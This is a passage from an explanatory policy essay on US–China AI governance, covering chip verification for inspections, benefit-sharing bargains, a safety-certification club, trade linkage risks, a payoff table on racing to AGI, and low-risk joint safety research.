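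- New chips could prove their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. This reveals less about the data centre, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could repeat part of it on computers that both governments trusted. The data centre would also have to show that its remaining chips had too little time for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many AI agreements with enough access, but most of the methods they review need years of development.

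Chip sales would also affect the inspections. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate AI computing in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must take part in monitoring. Inspectors who watched only American chips would miss a training run on Chinese ones, so China would have to declare its own chips too. The sale of a few thousand H200s is unlikely to be worth that loss of secrecy.

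### Sharing AI with states that accept limits

Countries that lag in AI might accept limits on its development in return for a share of its benefits. The leading states could give them money, computing power or access to models. The recipients would agree not to host unsupervised training of the most powerful models and to report any large collection of chips. This would serve the near-term aims of India and many African governments, which worry more about being excluded from AI's benefits than about catastrophe.

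These countries are not about to build frontier models, so they would give up little now by making the promise. It would matter mainly later, by preventing developers from moving to a country without rules. Such a bargain could therefore greatly increase participation but would do little to restrain the United States or China.

The kind of benefit affects how well the bargain holds. A company that gives away a model's weights, the numbers that contain what the model has learned, cannot get them back, but it can at any time cut off a customer who uses the model over the internet. Recipients who depend on internet access to a model may fear that the supplier will cut them off over an unrelated dispute.

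Computing power falls between the two, because a country can use the same chips to run an existing model or to train a new one. Scher and Thiergart suggest separating these uses by letting a group of, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send and receive text, but too slow for many groups to work together efficiently on a large training run. A hospital network in Kenya could then run an advanced model on local chips that would be nearly useless for building a more powerful one.

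Countries will give up less for benefits they expect to receive anyway. The United States already wants to export its AI to allies, and China offers developing countries open models and a new cooperation organisation. If one supplier adds safety conditions, its customers can turn to the other. To prevent this, the United States and China would have to set the same conditions, as nuclear suppliers did in 1992, but that would mean cooperating in a market where they compete for influence.

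American promises may also be hard to believe. The January 2025 rule that set countries' access to chips lasted only four months before Trump dropped it. In November 2026 he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, countries could still rent computing power inside the United States, but many governments want their own data centres so that they depend less on Washington.

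A promise to share the wealth from superintelligence once someone builds it would be even harder to believe, because a country that had gained overwhelming power would have little reason to pay others for restraint it no longer needed. Regular benefits that begin now are more credible.

### A club with a safety standard

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries' regulation of civilian AI. It would check whether each government had adequate rules and enforced them, but leave governments to supervise individual companies. Members could then refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. The proposal borrows from the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering.

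Members of the club would give one another access to their markets and accept audits. This would give companies that export AI products a near-term reason to defend the club, especially if they already face strict rules at home, because their competitors would have to meet similar standards.

The club's influence would depend on how much access to its members' markets is worth. Suppose meeting the standard costs a country 5, and access is worth 4 for the American market and 1 for each ordinary member's. Four ordinary members would offer only 4, too little to persuade the country to join, but the United States and two ordinary members would offer 6. Without the United States, the club would need six ordinary members to offer as much. The European Union could be a starting point because it has a large market and already regulates the most capable models. But if it enforced the rule against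 the United States, European companies would lose access to American AI, which might hurt Europe more than the United States.

A ban on importing goods made with uncertified AI models would be hard to enforce because customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a car whether such a model was used to design it. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. A narrower rule covering AI models, cloud services and chips would be easier to apply but would put less pressure on countries that mainly export other goods.

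Auditors would find it easier to check that a country has a regulator than to detect a secret training run. They would also face pressure to certify powerful countries. If members exempted an important partner, as nuclear suppliers did with India in 2008, other governments would have less reason to meet the standard. Since the proposal concerns civilian AI, a government could also move a dangerous project into its military.

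The United States could block the strongest version of this club by staying out. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation, which suggests he would do so. A later administration might join if American companies already had to meet similar rules at home, because certification would then impose few new costs on them and would restrain their foreign competitors.

### When safety becomes a hostage

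All three bargains would give governments more ways to end cooperation on safety. If the United States exchanged chips for inspections, China might expel the inspectors during an argument over tariffs. The truce expires in January 2027, and such arguments are likely to be common. An importing country could also misuse a safety standard to keep out safe foreign products.

Governments could reduce this danger by linking only the commitments that need an extra incentive. Both countries have their own reasons to keep an emergency channel, even when they are quarrelling, so they should leave it out of any trade bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when they supported opposite sides. Admitting foreign inspectors would by itself benefit China less, so inspection is a better candidate for linkage.

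The agreement could also limit what a government may do after a breach. If a company failed to report an incident, for example, the United States might suspend new chip licences for three months but leave existing contracts in place.

### Would the leading state gain anything?

A government that is ahead may see little reason to make concessions in return for a rival's restraint. The Chinese economist Cui Fan thinks the United States wants to manage risks with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That describes American policy in November 2026 fairly well, since the government discussed guardrails and tightened chip controls in the same week.

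*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even the likely winner of an AI race would do better not to race. The opposing view treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. On this view, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

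They object that this leaves out much of the danger to the winner. Racing makes developers more likely to lose control of their systems, and a rival that fears permanent defeat might start a war to prevent it. These risks could change the decision. Suppose, for example, that each state that races adds an expected loss of 1.5 to both states.

| What the two states do | Payoff without the added danger | Payoff with it |
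|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −1.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

A state that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too, which gives it 3 rather than 2.5. If it expects the rival to race, it will still race, which gives it −1 rather than −1.5. In this situation the leader would gain from an agreement it could verify, and might reasonably offer something in return for one. If the added loss were below 1, each state would race as before, and if it were above 2, each would hold back even if the other raced.

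Whether the leader would give something up for an agreement therefore depends on how dangerous its officials think racing is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would bring complete domination over the losers. An official who shared this doubt would expect to gain less from winning, so it would take less fear of disaster for them to prefer an agreement.

### Cooperation at low risk

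Rivals can also look for projects that help both without giving either an advantage. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risks was the "low-hanging fruit" in the short term. The United States took a small step of this kind in 1962, when a defence official publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. Soviet locks would also make Americans safer, because they could stop a rogue officer from launching a missile.

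AI safety research is not always easy to share, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon. In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined whether joint work on different kinds of safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to do together.

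The exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed could fit this description if the two governments chose the details carefully. They could compare how they decide when a model needs more testing, or how they keep a model isolated during a test. They would have good reason not to exchange the questions they use to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because the questions might contain useful information.

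Such projects require little sacrifice, so governments can start them without a trade concession, but this also means they do not restrain anyone's AI development. Joint work on verification could have the largest effect later. If American and Chinese engineers built a device that could show what a chip was doing without revealing a company's secrets, China would give up less by accepting inspections, and the United States could offer less in return.
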